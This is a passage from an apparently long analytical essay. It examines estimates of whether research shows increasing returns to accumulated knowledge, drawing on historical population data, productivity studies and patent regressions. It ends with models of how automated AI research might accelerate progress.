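These objections work well against the extreme case, in which φ is 4 and population has no effect, and the isolated regions also count against it. Neither rules out an intermediate case, such as a φ of 1.5 and a λ of 0.83, which fits a B of 1 equally well. It also wouldn't be so strange for φ to fall. If the easiest discoveries come first, an early period in which inventions made further inventions easier could be followed by one in which discoveries are harder to make, even as scientific methods improve.

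Kremer himself suggests that agriculture in the Americas may have been such an episode, a group of related inventions with a high φ, which would help to explain why his model underestimates the American population. The economist David Romer pointed out to him that a φ above 1 with λ below 1 could match that population, though it would not fit modern data.

### How much of the acceleration is real?

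All of this assumes that the population figures are accurate. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concluded that growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A one-off change fits at least as well. He also suspects, based on the history of farming, that Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to population growth before modern times.

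The early acceleration depends on which population estimates are used. On Kremer's main figures, population growth roughly doubled, from 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 to 0.073 per cent between then and 1600. These figures put world population at 170 million in the year 1. But the demographer John Durand's estimates, which Kremer also prints, have a midpoint of 300 million for that year and 510 million for 1500. With those numbers, growth slowed slightly, from 0.043 per cent a year before the year 1 to 0.035 per cent afterwards.

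Kremer responds to such doubts by arguing that errors in ancient growth rates, even if proportionally large, are small in absolute terms. Random errors also work against his hypothesis. If a population estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so low population appears to go with rapid growth. These points address doubts about whether growth has risen over the whole of history, but not about whether it rose between the invention of farming and 1500, when all the rates were tiny.

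Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use. He still preferred continuous acceleration to the main alternative, a series of three exponential phases. The alternative needs more parameters and fits very badly after 1500, where the data are best. But that period includes the Industrial Revolution, so a good fit there cannot show that growth had been accelerating for millennia.

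Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, examined newer data and found the hyperbola only in the recent part. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially, by about 0.036 per cent a year. Growth then sped up gradually, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1693, population switched to a much steeper hyperbola, on which a population of a given size added about four times as many people a year as on the earlier curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) likewise finds that von Foerster's formula works best for the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution.

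Yakovenko derives both curves from linear productivity, with knowledge growing in proportion to itself and to population. In his model, knowledge sets the growth rate of population, rather than its size as in Kremer's. A small population can then grow exponentially for thousands of years while knowledge hardly changes. Slow exponential growth at the start can therefore be consistent with a φ of 1. But such growth is hard to reconcile with people living close to the limit of what their technology could support, since without better technology the population would soon have stopped growing.

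The jump around 1693 needs a separate explanation, because the equations don't produce it. Yakovenko attributes it to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If coal let the same knowledge support more people, φ need not have changed.

Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, describe the past 12,000 years with a single equation, but they change a parameter between periods to produce the different growth regimes. An equation that flexible can fit almost any history, so its fit does little to show whether the pattern is an old trend or a recent break.

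### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman objects to Kremer's statistics for a different reason. Kremer adds a random error to the growth rate of each interval, whether the interval lasts ten years or a thousand. But a plague or a lucky invention early in an interval affects later growth, and these effects build up when growth depends on size. Roodman therefore uses the mathematics that financial economists apply to share prices, in which small random shocks arrive continuously and feed into later growth.

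Roodman applied the model mainly to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The growth rate rose with output to the power 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so it increased with the size of the economy, but less than in proportion. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argues that Garfinkel mostly tests whether this exponent is 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0, which is enough for a singularity. Projected forward from 2019, the fitted model reaches a singularity in a median year of 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast.

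To test how much the result depended on guesses about ancient times, Roodman raised and then lowered the early figures, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest. The exponent stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This is reassuring about errors that affect all the early figures together, but less so about an error in a single figure, such as the estimate for the year 1.

His results also contain an estimate of the returns to research. In the model, societies invest part of their output Y in technology, which grows by

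dA/dt = s·A^k·Y

apart from some depreciation. The exponent k came out at 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18. Roodman describes this as roughly constant returns: over the long run, a given amount of output bought about the same amount of new technology, however much already existed. He sees no clear trend towards ideas becoming harder to find over the whole of history, even if they have become so in the last 50 years.

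With population, capital and skills held constant, φ is k + 1, or about 1.2, rather than the 0 that this seems to imply. The research input here is a quantity of goods, not a number of people. Output is proportional to technology, so doubling A with those inputs fixed doubles output and therefore the resources for research.

This is the strongest evidence for increasing returns in the long historical record, but it is weak, because the estimate is only about one standard error above 1. It also assumes that capital, skills and population are all built up from output, and that together they have constant returns. Then φ equals 3 − 1/B, where B is now the exponent for output. Roodman fitted four versions of the data, with and without figures from before 10,000 BCE and with yearly or ten-yearly figures after 1950. His values of B ranged from 0.43 to 0.63, which correspond to values of φ from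 0.7 to 1.4. Even a minor choice, such as how often to sample the years after 1950, can move φ from one side of 1 to the other.

### Counting discoveries directly

Kremer and Roodman both infer technology from its effects on population or output. In *How does technology and population progress relate?* (2016), Dong, Li and colleagues instead compiled a time series of major advances in science and technology over the last 10,000 years and compared it with population. They found that the growth rate of science and technology was nonlinearly related to both population and population growth.

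In Kremer's simplest model, where φ and λ both equal 1, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. A non-linear relationship is therefore evidence against that model, but not against the general equation, in which the growth rate also depends on the existing stock of technology if φ differs from 1, and on a power of population if λ differs from 1.

A list of major advances also has problems as a measure of the knowledge stock. Someone has to decide which advances were major, and written records preserve far more of the recent ones. If historians miss half the important inventions of 3000 BCE but few of those of 1800 CE, part of the acceleration in their list will come from better record-keeping. Counting the wheel and the steam engine as one advance each is also a choice of unit for knowledge, and the value of φ depends on that choice.

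### Was the Industrial Revolution an episode of increasing returns?

If φ was ever above 1 for a time, it was most likely between about 1700 and 1900. Yakovenko's steeper curve begins in that period. In Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a model fitted only to data up to 1700 puts the world economy of 1820 below its actual level in 95 per cent of simulated histories. The actual figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the model's 90th percentile, even when it includes the rapid growth just before them. Kremer found a break in 1800 in some versions of his regression but not in others. He suggested that social and economic changes may have made each person more inventive, or that a group of related inventions may have made φ temporarily high.

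His own growth figures allow a rough check. Growth in income per person quadrupled over the nineteenth century, from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year. If the growth rate rose by a steady percentage each year, and income is a fair measure of technology, A, then technology roughly tripled. When λ is 1, the growth rate of technology is proportional to N·A^(φ−1), so the estimate of φ depends on how much the number of researchers, N, increased.

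| Increase in researchers, 1800–1900 | φ needed to quadruple growth |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (same as population) | 1.7 |
| 4-fold | 1 |
| 8-fold | 0.4 |
| 12-fold | 0 |

The number of people looking for new methods very probably grew faster than population in the nineteenth century. Engineering schools and research universities spread, the first industrial laboratories opened, and the share of people who could read a technical book rose enormously. If research had grown only as fast as population, the century would be a clear case of increasing returns. But if the number of people looking for new methods grew fourfold, which is a modest guess, linear productivity is enough. An eightfold increase would bring φ down to Kremer's 2/5.

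## Have increasing returns appeared in modern economies?

Abdih and Joutz estimated a φ of 1.44 for the United States between 1948 and 1997, which implies increasing returns to knowledge. Their finding makes growth theory's usual restriction of φ to at most 1 harder to defend. But most other evidence points to a lower figure, and their estimate may be mistaken.

Comparing population growth with economic growth can't show whether increasing returns have appeared. Kato (2016), in *Population, Economic Growth, and TFP in Developed Countries*, uses growth accounts for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1985 to 2010. Output grew by an average of 2.58 per cent a year, and rising productivity contributed 45.5 per cent of that growth. Kato also finds a negative relationship between population growth and economic growth. But φ describes how the output of a given number of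 researchers changes with the stock of knowledge, and this comparison measures neither the number of researchers nor what they add to that stock. More direct evidence begins with the observation Jones used to challenge Romer's model in 1995.

### Research multiplied, but growth did not

Jones observed that the number of American researchers rose about fivefold between 1950 and 1988, but growth did not rise. In the fuller equation, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to N^λ·q^(φ−1). If φ is 1 or more, a larger stock of knowledge never lowers the growth rate, so an increase in researchers has to raise it. In Abdih and Joutz's figures, the number of American scientists and engineers in research grew by 4.3 per cent a year between 1948 and 1997, while TFP growth fell from 2.1 per cent a year before 1973 to 0.7 per cent afterwards. If TFP is a fair measure of knowledge and nothing else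 made research less effective, φ must have been below 1, whatever the value of λ.

How far φ falls below 1 depends heavily on λ. If we treat TFP growth as steady at its average of 1.4 per cent, the semi-endogenous formula gives 1 − φ = λ × 4.3/1.4. With λ at 1, φ is about −2.1. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates of λ and found an average of only about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. With λ at 0.2, φ is about 0.4. The same history is therefore consistent with each researcher's absolute contribution falling as knowledge grows, if φ is negative, or rising, if φ is positive.

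In the late 1990s, several economists proposed a way to keep φ at 1 in spite of Jones's observation. They argued that a larger economy makes more kinds of product, so its researchers spread out. Fedderke and Liu (2016), in *Accounting for Productivity Growth*, write this version as

growth rate = c · (N/Q)^λ · q^(φ−1)

where Q is the number of products. If 100 researchers work on 10 products and, later, 1,000 work on 100, each product still has 10 people improving it. Every product can then improve at a constant percentage rate, with φ equal to 1, although total research has risen tenfold. Economists call this the Schumpeterian theory, after Joseph Schumpeter. National totals can't refute it, because it predicts the same totals as Jones's theory. One has to look at individual products.

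### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures the proportional productivity of research in several kinds of technology by dividing each technology's percentage growth by the research effort behind it. It measures effort as research spending divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the whole budget could have hired, even if a laboratory spent half of it on equipment.

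The 18-fold rise in the effort behind Moore's Law comes from this study. Proportional productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year between 1971 and 2014, while transistor numbers grew by about 35 per cent a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of 0.2, hence the φ of 0.8 for chips. The total fall in productivity depends on whose research is counted: it was 8-fold on the narrowest count of the industry's spending, 26-fold on a broad count and 347-fold for Intel alone. Because transistor numbers grew so fast, φ varies only between about 0.9 and 0.6 across this range.

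The 2017 working paper version of the study also gives β for other cases. The fourth column of the table below gives φ as 1 − β, which assumes λ is 1. The last column repeats the calculation with λ at 0.2. Crop research includes work on pesticides and herbicides as well as seeds.

| | Research effort, per year | Proportional productivity, per year | φ if λ = 1 | φ if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
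| US economy (TFP) | +4.3% | −5.1% | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Transistors per chip | +6.8% | −6.8% | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Corn yields | +4.2% | −6.2% | −3.5 | −1.1 |
| Soybean yields | +5.0% | −4.4% | −2.8 | 0.7 |
| Wheat yields | +1.7% | −3.3% | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| Cotton yields | +1.3% | +1.3% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Firms' sales, over three decades | +6.7% | −11.1% | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Cotton is the one case with increasing returns. Research effort on cotton rose only 1.7-fold between 1969 and 2009, while the growth rate of yields almost tripled. If effort includes only research on seeds, it rose more than tenfold, and φ drops to −1.5 with λ at 1, though φ is still about 2 with λ at 0.2. One crop out of four is weak evidence for a general pattern, especially because farm yields also depend on weather, pests and farmers' spending. A few poor years at the start of the series would make later growth look as if it had accelerated.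 Cotton shows that the method can detect increasing returns when growth speeds up, so the low values of φ elsewhere are not an artifact of the method.

Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine because they measure its progress in absolute amounts. American life expectancy has risen linearly since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. They also count the new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approves each year. Between 1970 and 2015, research effort rose ninefold and approvals per unit of effort fell fivefold. Research productivity therefore fell in absolute terms, so φ is negative if knowledge is measured by approved drugs. However, the number of drugs doesn't reflect how much good each one does.

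The other medical measure compares years of life saved with research effort, measured by scientific publications. In 1985, each publication on a cancer clinical trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 years to less than one.

Between 1975 and the mid-1980s, though, productivity in both kinds of cancer research rose substantially. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas may become easier to find at first and harder later, at least in some fields. That would be a short episode of rising productivity, and perhaps of increasing returns, in a modern science, but the measure is not good enough to establish it. It relies on the share of patients who survive for five years after diagnosis, which also rises when doctors find tumours earlier, even if nobody lives longer.

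The firms in the last row are publicly traded American companies. Among 469 firms with data for three decades, sales growth per unit of research effort fell ninefold on average, and it rose at only 12 per cent of them. Part of the decline probably has little to do with ideas, since successful companies tend to grow fastest when they are young and small. The firms with rising productivity are also poor evidence of increasing returns, because a company's sales can rise sharply when a competitor fails. In a large sample, this will happen to some firms while their research budgets are flat.

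### How much does the decline rule out?

If λ is 1 and research has not become less effective for unrelated reasons, φ is below 1 on any measure whose proportional productivity has fallen. The Schumpeterian theory also fails for chips and most of the crops, because proportional productivity fell within each product. The theory could still hold if all the growth in research had gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of people kept inventing new kinds of product at a steady percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but see no reason why that number would stay constant in a growing economy.

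In absolute terms, chip researchers add far more than they used to, but researchers in the economy as a whole add less. Economy-wide proportional productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while TFP roughly tripled, so the absolute gain in TFP per unit of research effort fell about 14-fold. For corn, the absolute gain fell about sevenfold. Most of these cases are therefore far from increasing returns, and chips come much closer than any other case except cotton.

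The figure for the whole economy depends on how researchers are counted. If universities now admit less gifted students than before, the average graduate's pay has risen more slowly than the pay of equally able researchers, and the method overstates the growth in effort. In the online appendix to the published study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) therefore add one percentage point a year to wage growth, which raises φ for the economy from −2.4 to −1.5. Using GDP per person instead of graduates' pay gives −1.6. The adjustments leave φ for chips at 0.8 and raise φ for cotton, with pesticide research included, to between 2.7 and 2.8.

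TFP is an uncertain measure of knowledge and can overstate or understate its growth. Jones points out that American growth over the past half-century owed a good deal to better schooling and a better match of people to jobs. To the extent that TFP includes such gains, ideas contributed less than TFP growth suggests, and the true φ is lower. Clancy's review of the evidence for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, cites work by the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes part of the slowdown since 2000 to causes such as higher spending on services and fewer people moving between regions. If those causes hid continued progress in technology, the true φ is higher.

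### Does TFP rise by constant amounts?

All these calculations treat steady growth as growth by a constant percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP instead grows linearly, across countries and periods. If TFP starts at 1 and gains 0.025 every year, its growth rate is 2.5 per cent at first and 1.25 per cent after 40 years, when TFP has doubled. After 60 years, TFP is 2.5 and its growth rate is 1 per cent. Constant growth of 2.5 per cent would have raised TFP to 4.4 by then.

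Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested linear against exponential growth using American data. Their Bayesian estimation favored linear growth even when they gave it a low prior probability. TFP series from other countries and professional forecasters' predictions also fitted linear growth and not exponential growth.

With a fixed number of researchers, constant yearly gains would mean constant productivity, or φ = 0. But the number of researchers was rising, so each of them must have contributed less and less. For the yearly gain, c·N^λ·q^φ, to stay the same, the fall in q^φ has to cancel the rise in N^λ. That requires

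φ = −λn/g

where n is the growth rate of the research workforce and g is that of TFP. With n at 4.3 per cent and g at 1.4 per cent, φ is −3.1 if λ is 1 and −0.6 if λ is 0.2. Both figures are exactly 1 lower than those calculated from the same growth rates on the assumption of exponential growth. An economist who thinks TFP grows exponentially and one who thinks it grows in a straight line will therefore disagree by a whole unit about φ, though neither of them can get it above 1 from a workforce that was growing.

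When TFP grows linearly, no single φ fits for long, because TFP's growth rate, g, keeps falling while the growth rate of research effort, n, does not. Research productivity then declines exponentially as TFP rises, as it did for the citation index that also grew linearly.

The post-war slowdown doesn't fit the straight line perfectly either. Growth was 2.1 per cent a year before 1973. If the same absolute gains had continued each year, growth would have slowed to about 1.4 per cent by the mid-1980s. In the figures Abdih and Joutz use, it averaged 0.7 per cent from 1973 to 1997, so the absolute gains had shrunk too.

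For earlier centuries, Philippon needs several straight lines, because the size of the yearly gain changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. If one smooth curve were drawn through the whole period, larger gains after a break would look like increasing returns. Three breaks in four centuries are too few to show whether accumulated knowledge caused them. Since the last break came around 1930, on this account the yearly gain in the industrial economies has not increased since the Second World War.

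### Why patents give a higher φ

The estimates above 1 come mostly from a different kind of study, which treats patents as the measure of knowledge and estimates φ and λ together by regression. The best documented is Abdih and Joutz's analysis of American data from 1948 to 1997. New knowledge is the number of patent applications by American inventors each year. The stock is the running total of applications by Americans and foreigners, with 15 per cent of it dropping out each year as old patents lose their relevance. The estimated long-run relationship is

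log(patents) = 1.44 · log(stock) + 0.21 · log(researchers) − 0.023 · year

The estimate of 1.44 has a standard error of 0.06, so it is statistically well above 1. When the stock includes only American patents, the estimate of φ is 1. Abdih and Joutz attribute the difference to researchers also drawing on foreign knowledge.

The last term of the equation, a time trend, greatly raises the estimate of φ. It lowers patenting by 2.3 per cent a year, regardless of the stock of knowledge or the number of researchers. On average, applications grew by 1.7 per cent a year, the stock by 1.9 per cent and researchers by 4.3 per cent. With λ at 0.21, the extra researchers account for 0.9 points of the growth in applications. If the stock accounts for the other 0.8 points, φ is about 0.4. But the stock must also offset the 2.3-point decline from the time trend, so it has to account for 3.1 points, which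 raises φ to about 1.6. The regression's figure is a little lower because it also allows for a jump in patenting after 1985.

So the result depends on what the trend represents. Abdih and Joutz follow the economist Zvi Griliches and interpret it as a declining tendency to patent inventions, because dealing with the patent system had become more expensive. If that is right, the trend belongs in the equation. But if research became harder because the easy inventions had been made, the trend includes an effect of accumulated knowledge that should instead lower φ. The stock of knowledge rises steadily over time, so half a century of national data can hardly separate its effect from the trend. If only 1.1 of the 2.3 points came from a lower tendency to patent, φ would be about 1.

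A second difficulty affects every study of this type. The patent stock is a sum of past patents, so the two series move together even if old patents help nobody. Suppose applications grow by 2 per cent a year for any reason, and 15 per cent of the stock drops out annually. The stock settles at about six times the yearly flow and also grows by 2 per cent, so a regression of one on the other gives a φ of 1.

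An acceleration in patent applications raises the estimate of φ. If applications stay at 100 a year long enough for the stock to settle at 667, and then grow by 5 per cent a year, they reach 163 a year after ten years of growth. That is an increase of 63 per cent, but the stock rises by only 32 per cent, because it still contains many patents from before the growth began. Comparing the two dates gives a φ of 1.7. American applications followed a roughly similar pattern, growing by 5.1 per cent a year from about 1985, after a 1982 court reform that some economists think made dubious patents easier to get and enforce. Abdih and Joutz argue that most of the surge was genuine innovation, but the acceleration inflates the estimate of φ either way.

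Abdih and Joutz guard against the danger that unrelated series can seem connected because both are rising. They test for cointegration, which means that some fixed combination of the series keeps returning to a stable level instead of drifting. But a steadily growing series is cointegrated with its own running total almost by definition, so the test can't show that old knowledge causes new knowledge. Other depreciation rates gave much the same results, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the stock is a sum of past applications whatever the rate.

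If these exponents described knowledge in general, growth would accelerate. With φ at 1.44, λ at 0.21, no time trend and the number of researchers increasing by 4.3 per cent a year, a stock that initially grew by 1.4 per cent a year would be growing by 3.6 per cent within 50 years. Neither TFP nor the patent stock showed any such acceleration.

Abdih and Joutz found that a 10 per cent larger patent stock raises TFP by only about 1 per cent, an effect they couldn't distinguish from zero. They suggest that researchers build on one another's work very effectively but firms are slow to put the results to use, which would explain Jones's observation.

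A gradual decline in the value of each successive patent can't explain why the patent and TFP estimates disagree if TFP is simply a power of the patent stock, because converting patents to TFP this way never moves φ from one side of 1 to the other. With the regression's estimated exponent of 0.108, a φ of 1.44 for patents would become a φ of about 5 for TFP. The two series must therefore measure different things. In the TFP regression, the patent stock accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of yearly growth, and most of the rest is an unexplained trend.

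### Other regressions, and their average

*Scale, Efficiency, and the Geography of Knowledge Production*, a study of scientific publications in many countries, cites two earlier works for estimates of φ above 1: a 2008 study of OECD countries by Jakob Madsen, and Fedderke and Liu's study of South Africa. The second citation needs some care, because Fedderke and Liu compare the Schumpeterian theory, in which φ equals 1, with Jones's, in which it is below 1. An individual estimate can be above 1, but neither theory predicts that. They conclude that the Schumpeterian theory better fits South African manufacturing as a whole and a group of 13 developed and developing countries from 1996 to 2010, while Jones's theory better fits manufacturing in six OECD countries.

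When Fedderke and Liu examine South African industries separately, they find support for φ = 1 in only a few, mainly chemicals, machinery, transport equipment, and iron and steel. They conclude that the sustained productivity growth associated with φ = 1 is relatively rare everywhere. Much of the productivity growth in a middle-income country also comes from adopting foreign inventions. A firm that already understands its machines can absorb foreign technology faster, which makes local knowledge look very productive, even though the research behind that technology was done elsewhere.

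Catching up probably explains the most extreme estimates too. The publications study finds an average φ of about 0.76, the same as Dolgonosov's fit to the world's articles. For Türkiye it finds 3.23, while the United States and Japan have much smaller or even negative values. If Turkish science had developed in isolation with a φ of 3.23, it would have been heading for a singularity within a few decades. Much more likely, Turkish researchers were joining an international literature that already existed. The study found no significant effect of the stock on a country's share of the most-cited 1 per cent of papers.

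*Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) pooled the published estimates of φ in a meta-analysis and found an average "less than but close to one". Estimates were higher in studies that included foreign knowledge, as in Abdih and Joutz's comparison, and lower in studies that covered only rich countries, used regional data, or measured the stock of knowledge by something other than patents. These differences all fit the explanations above. Dropping the patent stock removes at least one known cause of an artificial φ near 1, and restricting the sample to rich countries removes most of the catching up. Averaging can't correct an error that most of the studies share, so the average is best read as an upper estimate for countries at the frontier.

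Herzer reaches a similar conclusion in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*. Most tests of the two theories support the Schumpeterian one, but Herzer finds limitations in every study, including the use of patents to measure knowledge and the possibility of spurious regressions.

### Have ideas really become harder to find?

Much of the public argument has been about the title of Bloom and colleagues' study. They concede in the working paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been more accurate. Clancy illustrates the difference with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from about 100 to 150. Annual growth slowed from 1.5 per cent to 1 per cent, but the same research effort kept producing the same gain, which means φ was 0. Bloom and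 colleagues count only research aimed at corn yields, which rose fivefold, and therefore find that it became less productive, with a φ of −3.5. Both figures are well below 1, so corn research has no increasing returns on either estimate.

Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel made a more radical objection in 2021. As Clancy summarises it, they argue that progress consists mainly of creating new kinds of technology, so a study of horse breeding would miss the car. They also reject TFP as a measure of innovation. Clancy cites Kressel, another contributor to the same OECD volume, who makes the related point that engineers have improved the energy efficiency of chips and much else, not only the number of transistors.

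The objection is reasonable for any single product, but several of the measures would capture new kinds of technology. Years of life saved include the benefits of both chemotherapy and gene therapy, and a firm's sales grow whether it improves an old product or invents a new one. Research productivity fell by these measures too. Clancy reports that other economists found the same for firms in China and Germany, and that a study of many countries and industries between 1996 and 2015 found a general decline with some exceptions. None of these measures counts ideas directly, though, and Clancy doubts that anyone could.

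Measures of science itself are mixed and show little sign of increasing returns. According to Clancy, the number of papers per author hardly changed during the twentieth century and has risen slightly since. Because the stock of papers grew enormously in that time, φ was close to 0 when output is measured in papers. Dolgonosov's much higher figure comes from papers per inhabitant, which also rise when more people become scientists. The importance of the average paper may have fallen. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 per cent of Nobel Prizes in science went to work from the preceding 20 years, and the share is now closer to half. The number of exceptional scientists per head of population rose from 1750 until about 1950 and then fell. The rise is compatible with increasing returns, but it could also have occurred because a growing share of people had the chance to do science.

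**Less able researchers.** Measured research productivity may have fallen because researchers became less able on average, rather than because ideas became harder to find. When a profession expands, it may have to recruit people with less aptitude for it, and the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu have studied how this affects estimates of diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues' use of wages already allows for some of this effect, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to measured effort. Measured effort in the American economy rose 23-fold while TFP growth did not increase, so for φ to reach 1, the average quality of researchers would have had to fall by at least a factor of 23 beyond what their pay reflects.

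**Missing equipment.** Research uses instruments and computers as well as people, so a study that counts only people attributes the equipment's contribution to the stock of knowledge. Suppose the true φ is 0.6, doubling the equipment raises research output by 32 per cent (an exponent of 0.4), and equipment grows twice as fast as the stock of knowledge. A regression without equipment then gives a φ of 0.6 + 2 × 0.4, or 1.4. Bloom and colleagues do include spending on equipment, but they convert it at the wage rate. If computing became much cheaper relative to wages, laboratories got more research input for their money than this measure shows, and the true φ is even lower than they estimate. Leaving out equipment therefore can't explain why productivity studies fail to find increasing returns.

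**Worse markets and institutions.** The most recent critics accept that the numbers have declined but dispute the cause. An essay in the magazine Asterisk cites a growing body of evidence that ideas are no harder to find, and that markets have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity growth. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* also rejects the view that the nature of ideas is the cause. Clancy lists other possible causes, including companies' retreat from basic science, the ageing scientific workforce and the growing importance of citations in scientists' careers.

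In the fuller equation, all of these lower c, the efficiency of research, and leave φ unchanged. They are plausible for firms' sales and for TFP, which depend on how well new technology spreads. They are less plausible for the number of transistors on a chip, which is an engineering result from an industry with intense demand for it.

For φ to equal 1 in the American economy since the 1930s, efficiency (c) would have had to fall 41-fold if λ is 1. That is hard to believe of an economy whose universities and companies still lead in many fields. If λ is 0.2, c would have had to fall 3.3-fold for φ to equal 1, and nearly sixfold for φ to equal 1.5. These are large changes, but slower diffusion, defensive research by established companies and more administrative work for scientists might together account for a good part of the 3.3-fold fall.

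Increasing returns are much less plausible for chips. With λ at 0.2, φ is 1 if the efficiency of chip research fell by a factor of 1.8 between 1971 and 2014, which could easily have happened. But the number of transistors rose about three-million-fold in that time, so even slightly increasing returns would have had an enormous effect on growth. For φ to have been just 1.1, efficiency must have fallen about eightfold, even though chip designers gained computer-aided design and ever faster computers during those decades.

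## Could AI research show increasing returns, and has it?

When AI systems do the research, better software means more researchers. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI system on a fixed set of chips to improve AI software. If the copies find a way to halve the computing power each one needs, the same chips can run 2,000 copies. The workforce grows with the stock of knowledge, as population did for most of history. Growth can therefore accelerate even if φ stays below 1 and each improvement takes more work than the last.

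### The threshold r = 1

Let q be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let N be the number of AI researchers. In the fuller equation, efficiency grows at the rate g = c·N^λ·q^(φ−1). Erdil and colleagues combine the two exponents into one number, the returns to research effort:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

By the steady-growth formula, knowledge on a steady path grows r times as fast as research input.

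Now let the number of researchers be proportional to efficiency, as in the example of the copies. Replacing N with q gives

g ∝ q^(λ + φ − 1)

The growth rate rises with efficiency if λ is greater than 1 − φ, that is, if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate on a fixed set of chips. If r is below 1, growth slows.

The table shows a case on each side of the threshold, both with λ at 0.5. r is 0.83 when φ is 0.4 and 1.25 when φ is 0.6. Efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100 per cent a year. The second column shows what a workforce that stays at its original size would achieve with φ at 0.6.

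| Year | Fixed workforce | AI workforce, r = 0.83 | Growth rate | AI workforce, r = 1.25 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 83% | 9.3 | 125% |
| 5 | 15.6 | 58 | 67% | 1,024 | 200% |
| 8 | 36 | 357 | 56% | 9.8 million | 500% |
| 10 | 56 | 1,024 | 50% | infinite | – |

By year 5 of the last case, the number of researchers has grown 1,024-fold but the growth rate of efficiency has only doubled, so each researcher's contribution to that rate has fallen 512-fold. Ideas have become far harder to find in the economists' sense, yet efficiency in the equation still reaches infinity five years later.

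An r above 1 is therefore not evidence of increasing returns to the knowledge stock. An r of 1.25, for example, can come from a φ of 0.2 with a λ of 1, a φ of 0.6 with a λ of 0.5, or a φ of 0.84 with a λ of 0.2. A positive, finite r requires φ to be below 1. If φ is 1 or more, an AI workforce produces acceleration for any λ above zero.

The advantage of r is that one can estimate it without knowing λ, by dividing the growth rate of knowledge by the growth rate of research input. Bloom and colleagues' figures give an r of about 5 for transistors per chip and about 0.3 for the productivity of the American economy.

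Automation can set off a burst of progress even when r is below 1. Suppose AI suddenly multiplies research input by ten. If λ is 0.5, growth immediately becomes 3.2 times as fast. If r is 0.83, growth then slows, but takes almost seven years to return to its old rate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) consider three factors that shape such an episode: this initial speed-up, the returns to later research, and the distance to the physical limits of efficient computation. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, though such a year would not show whether r was above 1.

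### A network of research sectors

AI researchers could improve more than software. Davidson and colleagues model a network of research sectors and find that automation sets off two feedback loops. In the technological loop, discoveries and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

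A simplified example with two sectors shows why the network matters. Let r be 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips, so neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone. The number of AI researchers in each sector is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by computing power, so doubling both gives four times as many. If their product grows by 10 per cent a year, so does the number of researchers. In the long run, that supports 6 per cent growth in software and 5 per cent in chips. The total of 11 per cent is higher than the initial 10 per cent, so growth speeds up. In this example, an explosion occurs if the two values of r add up to more than 1.

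The economic loop works better with AI than with human researchers because the price of running an AI system, like that of other equipment, doesn't have to rise with wages.

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. This still happens with bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. The result depends heavily on the assumption of full automation in software, and the singularity is a mathematical property of the equation. Ord's argument about the length of each round of research also applies here, since companies still need time to train and test every new system.

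In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate*, the think tank Forethought puts the chance that the software loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. The paper draws on mathematical work by two of the same researchers, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. The software loop could start soonest because it needs no new factories, but it has the lowest estimated chance of sustaining an acceleration.

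### A century of progress in a decade

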